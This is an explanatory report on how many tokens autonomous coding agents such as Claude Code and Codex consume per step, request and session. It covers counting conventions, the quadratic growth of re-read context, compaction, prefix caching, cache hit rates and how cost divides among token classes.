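# How many tokens autonomous AI agents consume per task and per hour

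## What is counted when an agent's tokens are counted?

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model tools, such as a command line, a file editor or web search, and runs the model's tool calls until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and repair software. Providers measure and bill a model's work in tokens, the units of text it reads or writes. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Researchers also use tokens to compare how much computing, money or energy agents use.

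An agent's token total is easy to misread because it depends on the counting rule. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, logged one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks and counted almost a billion tokens. The same log yields between 168 thousand and 2.1 billion tokens, depending on the rule used.

### A bug fix in three steps

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that produces these totals. The agent assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the agent runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The cycle ends when the model responds with a message to the user and no tool call.

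Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The token counts in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent sends the model 10,000 tokens, consisting of its standing instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the developer's request. The model replies with a 100-token command that runs the test and prints the function being tested. The agent runs the command and gets back 1,900 tokens of error message and source code.

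The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent now sends 12,000 tokens: the original 10,000, the model's own 100 and the 1,900 of results. The model writes 300 tokens to correct a line and run the test again, and the result adds 700. On the third call the model reads 13,000 tokens and reports in 100 tokens that the test passes.

| Call | Total input | Of which read from cache | Of which processed anew | Output |
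|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sum | 35,000 | 22,000 | 13,000 | 500 |

A model's context is all the text it receives in one call. Here each new context begins with the whole previous one, unchanged, so the provider can cache its earlier processing and reuse it.

The job took 35,500 tokens of processing, but everything the model read and wrote comes to only 13,100 tokens if each token is counted once. Usage totals for agents are nearly always cumulative, so a token that stays in the context for 50 steps is counted 50 times. A 2,000-token source file that the agent opens once can therefore add 100,000 tokens of input. The model's output is also counted again when it is fed back in, so the 300 tokens it wrote on the second call count once as output and again as input on the third.

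*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one call to the model together with any tool calls it produces. A request is one task from the user and all the steps that answer it. A session is a continuing conversation that holds one or more requests and carries its context from each to the next. The bug fix is therefore one request of three steps. If the developer then asks for a second repair in the same session, the first step of that new request starts with the 13,100 tokens already in the context.

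Sources define "turn" and "request" differently. Bolin uses "turn" for a whole request, while *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) uses it for a single message from the model. The providers' documentation uses "request" for a single call. A whole request takes 8.8 steps on average in Zhu and colleagues' data, so misreading "per turn" can put a figure off by a factor of almost nine.

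### Four classes of token

Providers sort the tokens of each step into four classes. Uncached input is text that the model processes anew at the ordinary price. Cache writes are input that the model also processes anew, but the provider stores the result for later steps. Cache reads are input for which the provider reuses a stored result. Output is what the model generates, including tool calls and any reasoning before it acts. Uncached input and cache writes together make up the fresh input, and cache reads are the cached input.

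"Output" here excludes the output of tools. In the example, a command produced the 1,900 tokens of error message and code, and the model received them as input. Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that compress command results. They attribute most of the inflated claims of token savings they examined to confusion between what a tool produced, what reached the model and what the model generated.

The bill separates the classes because their prices differ widely. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, a cache write stored for five minutes costs 1.25 times as much as ordinary input, a cache read costs one fortieth as much as ordinary input, and output costs five times as much. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the ordinary rate for standard cache writes, starting with GPT-5.6. The price list that Zhu and colleagues used for the earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 has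 no separate rate for writes.

### The field called "input tokens"

Anthropic and OpenAI both return a usage record with every call, but they count input tokens differently. Anthropic's `input_tokens` field covers only the text after the last point at which the caller asked for caching. In Anthropic's example, a 50-token question about a 200,000-token document already in the cache is recorded as 50 input tokens, although the true input is 200,050. OpenAI's figure is the full total, and its record also lists the cached part separately. In OpenAI's example, an input of 12,000 tokens includes 4,000 read from the cache and 7,000 written to it, leaving 1,000 tokens of ordinary input.

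For the three-step bug fix, Claude's field would total close to zero and Codex's 35,000. The two figures are not comparable, because Claude's field counts only the tokens left over and Codex's counts all of them.

Zhu and colleagues had to merge logs from both agents, so they worked out a conversion. They call cached input "prefix" tokens and fresh input "append" tokens.

| Quantity | From Claude Code logs | From Codex logs |
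|---|---|---|
| Cached input (prefix) | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_input_tokens` |
| Fresh input (append) | `input_tokens` + `cache_creation_input_tokens` | `input_tokens_total` − `cached_input_tokens` |
| Output | `output_tokens` | `output_tokens` |

Total input is the sum of the first two rows in either case. The Codex formula still works now that OpenAI bills for cache writes, because those tokens remain in the total and count as fresh input. The conversion doesn't show which fresh input tokens were written to the cache. That distinction affects the price but hardly matters for a count.

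Vartziotis and colleagues recorded 3,723 calls by the main agent in their ten-week log. By the conversion above, the average call had about 266,000 tokens of input, but the average value of `input_tokens` was 45. An estimate of input based on that field alone would be too low by a factor of 5,900.

| What is added up in the ten-week log | Tokens | Share of the full count |
|---|---|---|
| `input_tokens` only | 167,541 | 0.017% |
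| `input_tokens` and output | 3,785,896 | 0.38% |
| Everything except cache reads | 52,087,949 | 5.2% |
| All four classes, each call once | 992,549,044 | 100% |
| All four classes, each log record once | 2,102,550,452 | 212% |

The last row shows an error in the other direction, an overcount. Claude Code writes a separate record for each block of a response, such as a passage of reasoning or a tool call, and each record repeats the usage figures for the whole response. One response in the log filled 17 records. Adding up the records therefore more than doubles the total, and nothing in the file looks wrong. Resumed sessions also inflate the count, because each new log file opens with a copy of the conversation it continues. Leaving those copies in would have overstated the researchers' totals by another 28%. The main log does, however, miss most of the tokens used by subagents, which are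 separate agents that the first one starts for part of the work.

Research papers also differ in which of these rules they use. *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents against published scientific results, reports input as the sum of uncached input, cache reads and cache writes, which covers everything the model processed. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), a study of how agents manage long contexts, counts only uncached input and output in its main tables, leaving out both cache reads and cache writes. Both rules are defensible and both papers state theirs, but on the engineer's log the second rule would give a total about 1/260 of a full count.

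Even the counts for output, the simplest class, can be incomplete. *NatureBench* found this in the logs for some models that ran inside Claude Code, and instead estimated their output at one token per four characters of English. Vendors also split text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens may hold more text from one model than from another. That difference is small compared with the factors in the table above.

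### TraceLab

TraceLab, which Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, is the fullest public record of agents in daily use. Claude Code and Codex log every session by default, including times and token usage for each call. The researchers collected these logs from 43 developers, covering 23 models from September 2025 to June 2026, and converted them into a table with one row per step. To protect privacy, they replaced the text of messages and tool results with its length.

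| | Claude Code | Codex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 37 | 22 | 43 |
| Sessions | 2,676 | 1,589 | 4,265 |
| Steps | 140,338 | 216,823 | 357,161 |
| Total input tokens | 28.47 billion | 26.43 billion | 54.90 billion |
| of which cached | 27.28 billion | 25.29 billion | 52.56 billion |
| of which fresh | 1.19 billion | 1.15 billion | 2.34 billion |
| Output tokens | 96.9 million | 90.1 million | 186.9 million |

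Cached input makes up 95.4% of all tokens in the trace, fresh input 4.2% and output 0.3%. In the engineer's log the shares are 94.8%, 4.9% and 0.4%. The shares are similar even though the two groups are on different continents, but both logs come from people doing technical research and both include Claude Code. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on software that turns text into tokens, separately analyzes the released TraceLab files and reports the same totals. It also reports that the median ratio of total input to fresh input in a single step was 155 for Claude Code and 119 for Codex.

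Fresh input is still not the same as new text. When a developer leaves a session alone for long enough, the provider drops the stored context, and the next step has to process all of it again at the full rate. Zhu and colleagues estimated the part that was really new by taking the growth of the context at each step and subtracting what the model had just written. They got 430 million tokens, or 19% of the fresh input they examined. With the 187 million tokens of output, the distinct text in the trace comes to roughly 0.6 billion tokens, against 55 billion processed, so the models went over each token of text nearly 90 times on average. (The estimate leaves out the opening prompts of sessions, so the real ratio is probably a little lower.)

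SyFI has since posted a second release on its project site, *TraceLab*. It is about twice the size of the first, with 52 users, 8,058 sessions, 665,453 steps and 114.2 billion input tokens. The cached share of input is 95.6%, against 95.7% in the first release, so it seems stable as the pool grows. The detailed published analysis covers the first release.

According to SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), the post that announced the release, the sessions come from the group's own daily research and development. This is the data's main weakness, because the group builds and studies the systems that run language models. Its work may involve longer contexts, or longer waits for experiments, than that of a developer who maintains a shop's website, and the trace can't be used to check this. The trace also covers only programming, and only what the logs on a user's machine record. Its most common models,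 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, now have successors.

A second limit, which matters more for questions about autonomous agents, is that people steer many of these sessions. Half contain a single request, but the average is 9.2 and a tenth have 18 or more. Waiting for a person took up 92.3% of total session time. Stored context expires during these pauses, which raises fresh input, and an agent working alone would avoid most of that increase. Its contexts might also differ in length, because nobody would step in to redirect it or start afresh.

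The totals also lean towards heavy use. The median session has 15 steps that follow a tool result, while the mean is 74, so a small number of very long sessions supply much of the 54.9 billion tokens. TraceLab's averages describe where the tokens went, which is what a provider planning capacity needs to know, but the medians are a safer guide to a typical session.

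## Why does an agent use so many more tokens than a chat?

A chat calls the model once for each message a person types, while an agent calls it again after every tool result, often dozens of times for one request. The context grows with each call, so later steps use more input tokens than earlier ones, and a job with twice as many steps uses more than twice the input tokens.

### Total input over n steps

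Suppose the context holds C tokens at the first step and grows by g tokens at each later step. The model reads C tokens at the first step, C + g at the second, C + 2g at the third, and C + (n − 1)g at the last of n steps. The sum contains C n times. It contains g 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) times, which comes to n(n − 1)/2. So:

total input = nC + g · n(n − 1)/2

Token use from the starting context rises in proportion to the number of steps, while token use from the context's growth rises roughly with the square of that number.

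SyFI reports that in its TraceLab data, the context grew by an average of 1,719 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. These averages exclude the steps at which the context shrank, which made up less than 4% of steps in either agent. A realistic round value for g is therefore 1,750 tokens. About 520 of those are the model's own output from the previous step, and most of the rest are tool results.

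The starting context is harder to estimate because it depends on the agent's instructions, the number of tools it has and any notes a developer keeps for it in project files, so the 20,000 tokens used here are an assumption. Output is 523 tokens a step, which is TraceLab's total output divided by its 357,161 steps.

| Steps | Context at the last step | Total input | Total output | Input per output token |
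|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 523 | 38 |
| 10 | 35,750 | 278,750 | 5,230 | 53 |
| 50 | 105,750 | 3,143,750 | 26,150 | 120 |
| 100 | 193,250 | 10,662,500 | 52,300 | 204 |

In a ten-step job, re-reading the starting context accounts for 200,000 of the 278,750 input tokens, so the agent's tool descriptions can add more to the total in a job this short than anything it looks up. By step 24, re-reading the text added during the job accounts for more of the input than the starting context does, and by step 100 it accounts for 81%. Doubling the job from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the input by 3.4. Doubling the assumed starting context from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens has a smaller effect, raising the 50-step total by about a third.

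These figures are low compared with real use. The average step in TraceLab had about 154,000 input tokens, and the trace overall has 294 input tokens for each output token, because so many of its steps come from very long sessions.

Real contexts also grow in jumps. The median step in TraceLab took in fewer than 900 fresh tokens, about half the average growth, because occasional large tool results raise the average. These results add more to the total when they arrive early. If a 10,000-token error log enters the context at step 5 of a 50-step job, the model reads it 46 times, which adds 460,000 tokens. If the same log arrives at step 45, it adds only 60,000.

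People who build agents often call this growth quadratic, but it is quadratic in the number of steps, not in the length of the context. *Expensively Quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, explains that the amount of re-reading depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls. If a context grows evenly from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, it averages 60,000, so an agent that gets there in 20 steps reads 1.2 million tokens, and one that takes 100 steps reads 6 million.

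exe.dev draws a practical lesson from this. Some agents refuse to pass a long tool result to the model, in order to save tokens. If the model needs the whole file anyway, it will fetch it in five calls where one would have done. With 60,000 tokens already in the context, the four extra calls add about 240,000 tokens of input.

Caching reduces the computation required but not the token totals. Bolin accepts that the amount of data the Codex loop sends grows quadratically, but explains that cache hits make the model's work grow linearly. With perfect caching, the model in the 50-step example would process only 105,750 input tokens, or 3.4% of the input it received, without help from the cache. The observed share in TraceLab is 4.3%, close to the simple formula's result.

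### A five-turn chat

The same arithmetic applies to a conversation with a chatbot. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. The conversations averaged 4.6 turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. Messages averaged 135 tokens and replies 1,115.

In a five-turn chat with messages and replies of that size, the model first reads 135 tokens. Each later call adds the previous reply and a new message to the input, or 1,250 tokens. The total input is 5 × 135 + 1,250 × 10 = 13,175 tokens, and the output is 5,575. The chat uses 18,750 tokens, with 2.4 input tokens for each output token.

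The 50-step agent uses 3.17 million tokens, 169 times as many as the chat. It makes ten times as many calls, and its average call carries 24 times as much context, partly because the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The amount of text each step adds explains little of the gap, since the agent's 1,750 tokens are only 1.4 times the chat's 1,250.

An agent makes so many model calls because nobody has to type between them. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) recorded members of their lab using Claude Code on real software projects. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as user messages did.

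The size of the gap also depends on which collection of chats is used for comparison. Yan and colleagues list the same averages for earlier collections, including ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from a public demonstration site. The formula turns those averages into totals.

| Chat | Turns | Tokens per message | Tokens per reply | Total tokens | 50-step agent as a multiple |
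|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M average | 2 | 70 | 216 | 858 | about 3,700 |
| One exchange of ShareChat size | 1 | 135 | 1,115 | 1,250 | about 2,500 |
| ShareGPT average | 3.5 | 94 | 348 | about 3,500 | about 900 |
| Five turns of ShareChat size | 5 | 135 | 1,115 | 18,750 | 169 |

The multiple varies by a factor of 22 across the rows, even though the agent is the same in each. Chat length also differs between products. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyzes part of the ShareChat data, gives a mean of 7.5 exchanges per chat and a median of 3 for ChatGPT, but a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1 for Perplexity. With messages and replies of ShareChat size, 7.5 exchanges take about 40,000 tokens and three take 7,500. A few long chats therefore raise the average total well above what a typical chat uses.

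These chat totals are probably somewhat low because they leave out the standing instructions that a chatbot company adds to each call. Adding 2,000 tokens of instructions per call would raise the five-turn total from 18,750 to 28,750 and reduce the agent's multiple from 169 to 110.

### What happens when the context is full

The quadratic growth can't continue forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Agents deal with this limit by compaction, which replaces a long context with a short summary. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces the accumulated input with a much smaller list of items that represents what has happened so far, and continues from there. Early versions compacted only when the user typed a command, but Codex now does it automatically.

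The context then grows steadily to the limit, shrinks when it is compacted, and grows again. If it grows from S tokens to L tokens each time, the agent reads an average of about (S + L)/2 tokens per step, however long the job lasts. Total input therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps once compaction has begun.

If we assume that the same agent compacts its context at 200,000 tokens and keeps 30,000 tokens of instructions and summary, the context first fills after 103 steps. Each later refill takes 98 steps, at an average of about 115,000 input tokens per step.

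| Steps | Total input without a limit | Total input with compaction at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 million | 10.7 million |
| 200 | 38.8 million | 22.3 million |
| 500 | 228 million | 56 million |
| 1,000 | 894 million | 113 million |

Making the summaries adds a little to the right-hand column, because the model has to read the full context once more each time. That comes to about 2 million tokens over 1,000 steps. These token counts don't measure how well the agent can work from a summary.

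A larger context window makes long jobs use more tokens, unless something empties the context before it fills. If the agent compacted at 900,000 tokens instead of 200,000, the average step over many compaction cycles would read 465,000. TraceLab shows this kind of difference between Claude Code and Codex. The top 1% of Claude Code steps read at least 918,000 tokens from the cache, compared with 231,000 for Codex. The medians are close, at 126,000 for Claude Code and 116,000 for Codex, but the means are 194,000 and 117,000.

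SyFI identified compactions from the token counts. It counted a drop as a compaction if the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens in one step, was at 75% or more of the session's maximum before the drop, and stayed below 75% of its earlier level for the next three steps. This definition misses compactions of short contexts, but it excludes brief dips.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
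| Compactions | 284 | 1,235 | 1,519 |
| Sessions with at least one | 4.5% | 18.4% | 9.7% |
| Average number in those sessions | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Share that came after a tool result | 63% | 92% | 86.5% |

SyFI attributes the higher compaction rate in Codex to its shorter context window. Most compactions happened in the middle of a request, while the agent was working on its own, so they resulted more from long autonomous runs than from long conversations.

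Nine in ten sessions never reached the limit, but the ones that did were long and make up a large share of the totals. As a rough estimate for Codex, a context that grows from 30,000 to 230,000 tokens at 1,838 tokens a step takes about 109 steps to do so. At that rate, the growth before the 1,235 compactions would take about 135,000 steps, or about 60% of all the Codex steps in the trace. The midpoint of that growth is 130,000 tokens, close to the actual Codex average of 122,000 input tokens per step. For heavy users of Codex, the sawtooth is therefore probably a better guide to token use than the quadratic curve.

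### 1,200 times a coding chat

The largest published multipliers come from an experiment on short, self-contained jobs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source agent OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, with tests to check each solution. They used eight models from 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attempted each problem four times without human intervention, for a total of 16,000 runs. OpenHands carried the whole history forward unchanged at each step, so these runs follow the quadratic formula rather than the sawtooth.

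The researchers compared the agents' token use with that of two existing collections of coding work done without tools. One is a set of conversations about code from ShareGPT. The other is CRUXEval, a set of problems in which a model reasons about what a short program does and answers in a single response. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a CRUXEval problem. The paper's abstract gives a single rounded figure of 1,000 for both.

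Most of the extra tokens are input. In *Observations on AI agent token consumption*, a commentary on the study, Flowstate, a company that monitors its customers' AI traffic, gives input-to-output ratios of about 153 to 1 for the agents, 1.33 to 1 for the chats and 0.16 to 1 for the reasoning problems. The formula's ratio at 50 steps, 120 to 1, is in the same range as the agents'.

The multiplier of 1,200 looks sound for the comparison the researchers made, but they used a short chat. An average ShareGPT conversation takes about 3,500 tokens by the formula. A five-turn chat of ShareChat size takes more than five times as many, mainly because chatbots' replies are longer in ShareChat. The same agents would use a little over 200 times as many tokens as that longer chat. The length of the job affects the multiplier just as much. The worked example takes about 80 times as many tokens as the average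 ShareGPT conversation at ten steps, and 3,000 times as many at 100.

Each step an agent takes adds a roughly constant number of tokens to its context, so the context grows linearly and the running total of input tokens grows quadratically. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap between agents and chats to "exponential growth" of input tokens, but that is the wrong term, because exponential growth would multiply the context by a constant factor at each step. A 20,000-token context that gains 1,750 tokens per step reaches 193,250 tokens by step 100, whereas one that kept growing by the first step's percentage would pass 80 million.

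The researchers' own data fit the quadratic account. In a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they traced step by step, the cost of reading the cached context rose gradually and steadily, with separate spikes where the agent opened files or ran tests. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026), a Stanford newsletter item about the study, compares the process to a snowball. The comparison fits the running total, which rises faster and faster, better than it fits the context.

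### Why published multipliers run from 4 to 3,500

Other published figures are far lower. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Research, a system in which several agents investigate a question in parallel. Gartner (2026), a market research company, gives a range for agents in general, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) cites one for coding agents.

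| Source | Multiplier | What uses the tokens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for Anthropic | about 4 | one agent | a simple chat |
| Epoch AI, for Anthropic | 15 | several agents together | a simple chat |
| Gartner | 5 to 30 | an agent's task | a standard chatbot |
| Newsroom America | 10 to 50 | one coding task | a simple chat prompt |
| Bai and colleagues | 1,200 | one coding task | a coding chat of several turns |
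| Bai and colleagues | 3,500 | one coding task | a reasoning problem with one response |

Claude Research used 15 times as many tokens as a chat and 3.75 times as many as a single agent, so a single agent used 4 times as many as a chat.

The length of the job and the chat it is compared with can explain much of this spread, and the rule for counting tokens can explain just as much. Here are the 50-step agent and the five-turn chat under four counting rules, assuming every possible cache read succeeds.

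| What counts | 50-step agent | Five-turn chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 26,150 | 5,575 | 4.7 |
| Fresh input and output | 131,900 | 10,710 | 12 |
| All the text, each token once | 106,273 | 6,250 | 17 |
| All input and output at every call | 3,169,900 | 18,750 | 169 |

Comparing the same agent run with the same chat can therefore give a multiplier of 5, 12, 17 or 169. The low published figures resemble the first three rows, but that doesn't prove that Anthropic or Gartner left out cached input, since a short agent run or a long chat would also lower the ratio. On a full count, four times the five-turn chat is only 75,000 tokens, and the worked example passes that total on its fourth step. A multiplier of 4 is therefore a poor way to estimate how many tokens a coding agent will process in a long job. Anthropic's figures also describe research agents, whose runs may differ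 in length from those of coding agents.

The range of "10 to 50 times" has a weaker source than its usual attribution suggests. Newsroom America credits it to MIT Technology Review, where it appeared on November 2, 2026, in *Stop counting tokens, start counting what ships*. The computer company HPE produced that article, not the magazine's editorial staff. The article recommends moving routine coding work to models that a company runs on its own premises, and HPE sells equipment for this.

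The range may still be right for small jobs. If a simple chat prompt and its reply take 1,250 tokens, 50 times that is 62,500, which the worked example reaches within three steps. The median request in TraceLab takes about two steps, but the mean is close to nine. Nine steps from a fresh start take about 250,000 tokens, or 200 times as many as the chat exchange.

Tiwari and colleagues found that the ratio of input to output tokens was about 21 times higher in their Claude Code sessions than in chatbot conversations. This figure compares two ratios, so it doesn't measure how many more tokens an agent session uses in total. They compared individual model calls and treated all input as if the provider had no cache. Their set of sessions is small, at about 10 million tokens from a single lab. In the worked example, the agent's ratio of input to output is a similar 23 times the five-turn chat's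 at ten steps, and 51 times at 50 steps.

PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports a figure from OpenRouter, a service that routes calls to many companies' models. Agents there use nearly five times as many tokens as human users. This ratio compares totals for the whole platform, and the agents' total has grown about fourteenfold since February 2026. The ratio can rise because people run more agents, even if each task uses the same number of tokens.

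## How much of the re-reading comes from a cache, and what does it still cost?

About 95% of a coding agent's input tokens come from a cache, at a fraction of the ordinary price. But an agent reads so many cached tokens that they can still cost more than everything else combined. The hardware also rereads them for every token the model writes.

### From first processing to expiry

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model uses a process called attention, in which it compares its current state with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the result determines how much of each token's value it takes in. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they don't change when text is added at the end.

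Prefix caching relies on this property. At the first step of a job, the model processes the whole prompt, and the server keeps the keys and values. At the next step, the server compares the new prompt with the stored text from the first token onward and loads the keys and values up to the point where they stop matching. The model then processes only the rest, which was 2,000 of the 12,000 input tokens in the second call of the bug fix.

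The cache covers only the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier prompt from the first token on. *The Storage View of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) explains that servers store keys and values in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. A server can reuse a block only if the new prompt has the same tokens in that block and before it. If the date near the top of an agent's instructions changes, the server therefore can't reuse the cache for anything after the date. Compaction also causes a miss, because a summary replaces the text that the stored blocks depended on.

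How an agent organizes its work therefore affects caching more than how often it calls the model. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of block reads that a cache could serve if it had unlimited space and never deleted anything. The share was 98% for a coding agent that made 46.8 calls per session in one growing context while working on SWE-bench problems. It was only 20% for Open Deep Research, an agent that divides a question among several researchers. That agent made 39.5 calls per task but spread them over about 33 separate contexts.

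Real caches delete stored text after a period without use. In TraceLab, SyFI found that steps with low hit rates began to appear after pauses of five minutes, and that almost every step missed the cache after an hour. *TokTier* reports from the same data that the cache supplied an average of 96% of a step's input after a pause of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes, 58% after 15 minutes to an hour, and 17% after more than an hour.

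### Hit rates in daily use and in automated runs

TraceLab's overall cache hit rate was 95.7%. The rate was 97.5% for steps that followed a tool result and 84.4% for steps that followed a user's message. The second rate is lower because people often take longer than five minutes to reply. Steps that followed a user's message made up a tenth of all steps but half of the fresh input.

Other logs have similar rates. *TokTier* analyzes the usage of six people on nine machines and a public set of runs in which Codex worked alone on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of long programming problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 automated runs of the open-weight model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks.

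| Log | Who or what was working | Cache hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| SyFI | 43 developers with Claude Code and Codex | 95.7% |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | one engineer with Claude Code | 95.1% |
| *TokTier* | six users with Claude Code and Codex | 94.1% |
| *TokTier*, public runs | Codex working alone | 94.2% |
| Smékal | Kimi K3 working alone | 96.3% |

Agents that work alone don't have to wait for a person, but the length of a job still limits their hit rate, because the model has to process every token at least once. In the worked example from the previous section, perfect caching would give a hit rate of 87.2% over 10 steps, 94.8% over 30, 96.6% over 50 and 98.2% over 100. The public Codex runs had a median of 30 calls, so their 94.2% hit rate is about what good caching would produce.

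TraceLab allows a better estimate for long autonomous work. SyFI calculated that if the cache never expired while a person was thinking, fresh input would fall from 2.34 billion tokens to 1.26 billion, raising the overall hit rate to 97.7%. SyFI treats this reduction as an upper bound on the saving.

Cache misses are a small share of input but cause most of the processing. SyFI's headline figure is that misses caused 3.8 times more processing than new text did, but its detailed results give a ratio of 5.3. After the opening step of each session, the models processed 2.27 billion fresh tokens, which is 5.3 times the 430 million tokens of new text. The 3.8 figure seems to exclude the new text and the models' 187 million output tokens, which leaves 1.65 billion tokens, or 3.8 times the new text.

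A model's output tokens can add to the uncached input at the next step. The model has already computed keys and values for those tokens, so the server could keep them. SyFI infers from the token counts that Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly discard them and process the output again as fresh input, while GPT-5.4 mostly reuses them.

### From dollars to tokens

The median step in TraceLab had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 fresh input tokens and 214 output tokens. Such a step costs seven cents at the rates SyFI lists for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, with fresh input priced as a five-minute cache write.

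| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 119,000 | $0.50 | $0.0595 | 84.6% |
| Fresh input | 875 | $6.25 | $0.0055 | 7.8% |
| Output | 214 | $25.00 | $0.0054 | 7.6% |
| Total | 120,089 | | $0.0703 | 100% |

Without a cache, the same step would cost about 60 cents at the ordinary input price of $5 per million tokens. If a developer returns from lunch to a session of this size and the next request misses the cache, processing the 119,000 tokens again costs 74 cents, 12.5 times the cost of reading them from the cache. These occasional large misses explain why fresh input makes up 29.2% of the cost of the whole trace but only 7.8% of the cost of a median step.

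SyFI estimates that all the work in TraceLab would cost $40,431 at list prices. That averages about $0.73 per million tokens across the 55.09 billion tokens of input and output. The average is $0.79 for Claude Code and $0.67 for Codex.

Dividing reported spending by this blended price gives a rough token count, but only for work that resembles TraceLab. The next table applies the Opus rates to the worked examples, assuming that every possible cache read succeeds.

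| Work | Total tokens | Cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-turn chat | 18,750 | $0.18 | $9.36 |
| Agent, 10 steps | 283,980 | $0.48 | $1.68 |
| Agent, 50 steps | 3,169,900 | $2.83 | $0.89 |
| Agent, 100 steps | 10,714,800 | $7.75 | $0.72 |

At $0.73 per million tokens, the chat's 18 cents would convert to 240,000 tokens, 13 times the true number. The same conversion would give more than twice the true number for a ten-step job. It works best for long sessions, where cached input outweighs everything else.

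The number of tokens a dollar buys also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a fifth as much as Opus for every class of token, so the same spending buys five times as many. Cache reads cost a tenth of the ordinary input price for all the models in SyFI's list, but only a fortieth for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. If we apply Fable's ratios to TraceLab's tokens, the blended price falls from about 16.5% of the ordinary input price to 9.4%, so a dollar would buy about 1.8 times as many tokens at the same input price. Spending on flat subscriptions can't be converted this way because they have no price per token.

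### What takes the largest share of the money?

Studies disagree about whether cached input is the largest part of an agent's cost. In TraceLab, cached input accounted for 59.5% of the cost, fresh input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were also the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on SWE-bench Verified. But Smékal attributes 51.1% of the cost of the Kimi K3 runs to output and 13.4% to fresh input, which leaves 35.5% for cached input.

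Different price ratios can't explain the disagreement. The token and dollar shares Smékal reports imply that an output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one. The ratio is also 50 for all the Claude models in SyFI's price list, and 60 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

This depends on how many cached tokens an agent reads for each token it writes. If an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token, cached input costs more in total once the agent reads more than 50 cached tokens per output token. The ratio was 281 in TraceLab, 260 in the engineer's log that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, and about 35 in the Kimi K3 runs.

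| Tokens and prices | Cached tokens per output token | Output price ÷ cached price | Cost of cached input | Cost of fresh input | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab, SyFI's price list | 281 | 50 to 60 | 59.5% | 29.2% | 11.2% |
| Engineer's log, Opus price ratios | 260 | 50 | 54.5% | 35.1% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K3 runs, list prices | 35 | 50 | 35.5% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| TraceLab, Fable 5.2 price ratios | 281 | 200 | 25.4% | 56.5% | 18.1% |

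Short contexts are a likely reason for the low ratio of cached tokens to output in the Kimi runs. Smékal used a minimal agent that had about 1,100 tokens of standing instructions and started fresh for each task. The median run took between 12 and 38 steps, depending on the task. In TraceLab, the average step wrote 523 tokens and read about 147,000 from the cache. If Kimi K3 also wrote 523 tokens per step, a ratio of 35 would mean that it read an average of about 18,000 cached tokens per step. But it may have written more, and the published shares don't show whether the low ratio comes from longer output or shorter contexts.

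More reasoning doesn't necessarily increase output's share of the cost. Smékal ran every task at several levels of thinking effort. From the lowest level to the highest, output's share fell from 53.6% to 50.0%, and the number of cached tokens read per output token rose from 25 to 38.

The ratio of input to output tokens can vary widely even on the same type of task. Bai and colleagues and Smékal both used problems from SWE-bench Verified, but Bai and colleagues' agents averaged about 153 input tokens for each output token, while Smékal's Kimi K3 runs had 36. The models and the agent programs both differed, and either could explain the gap.

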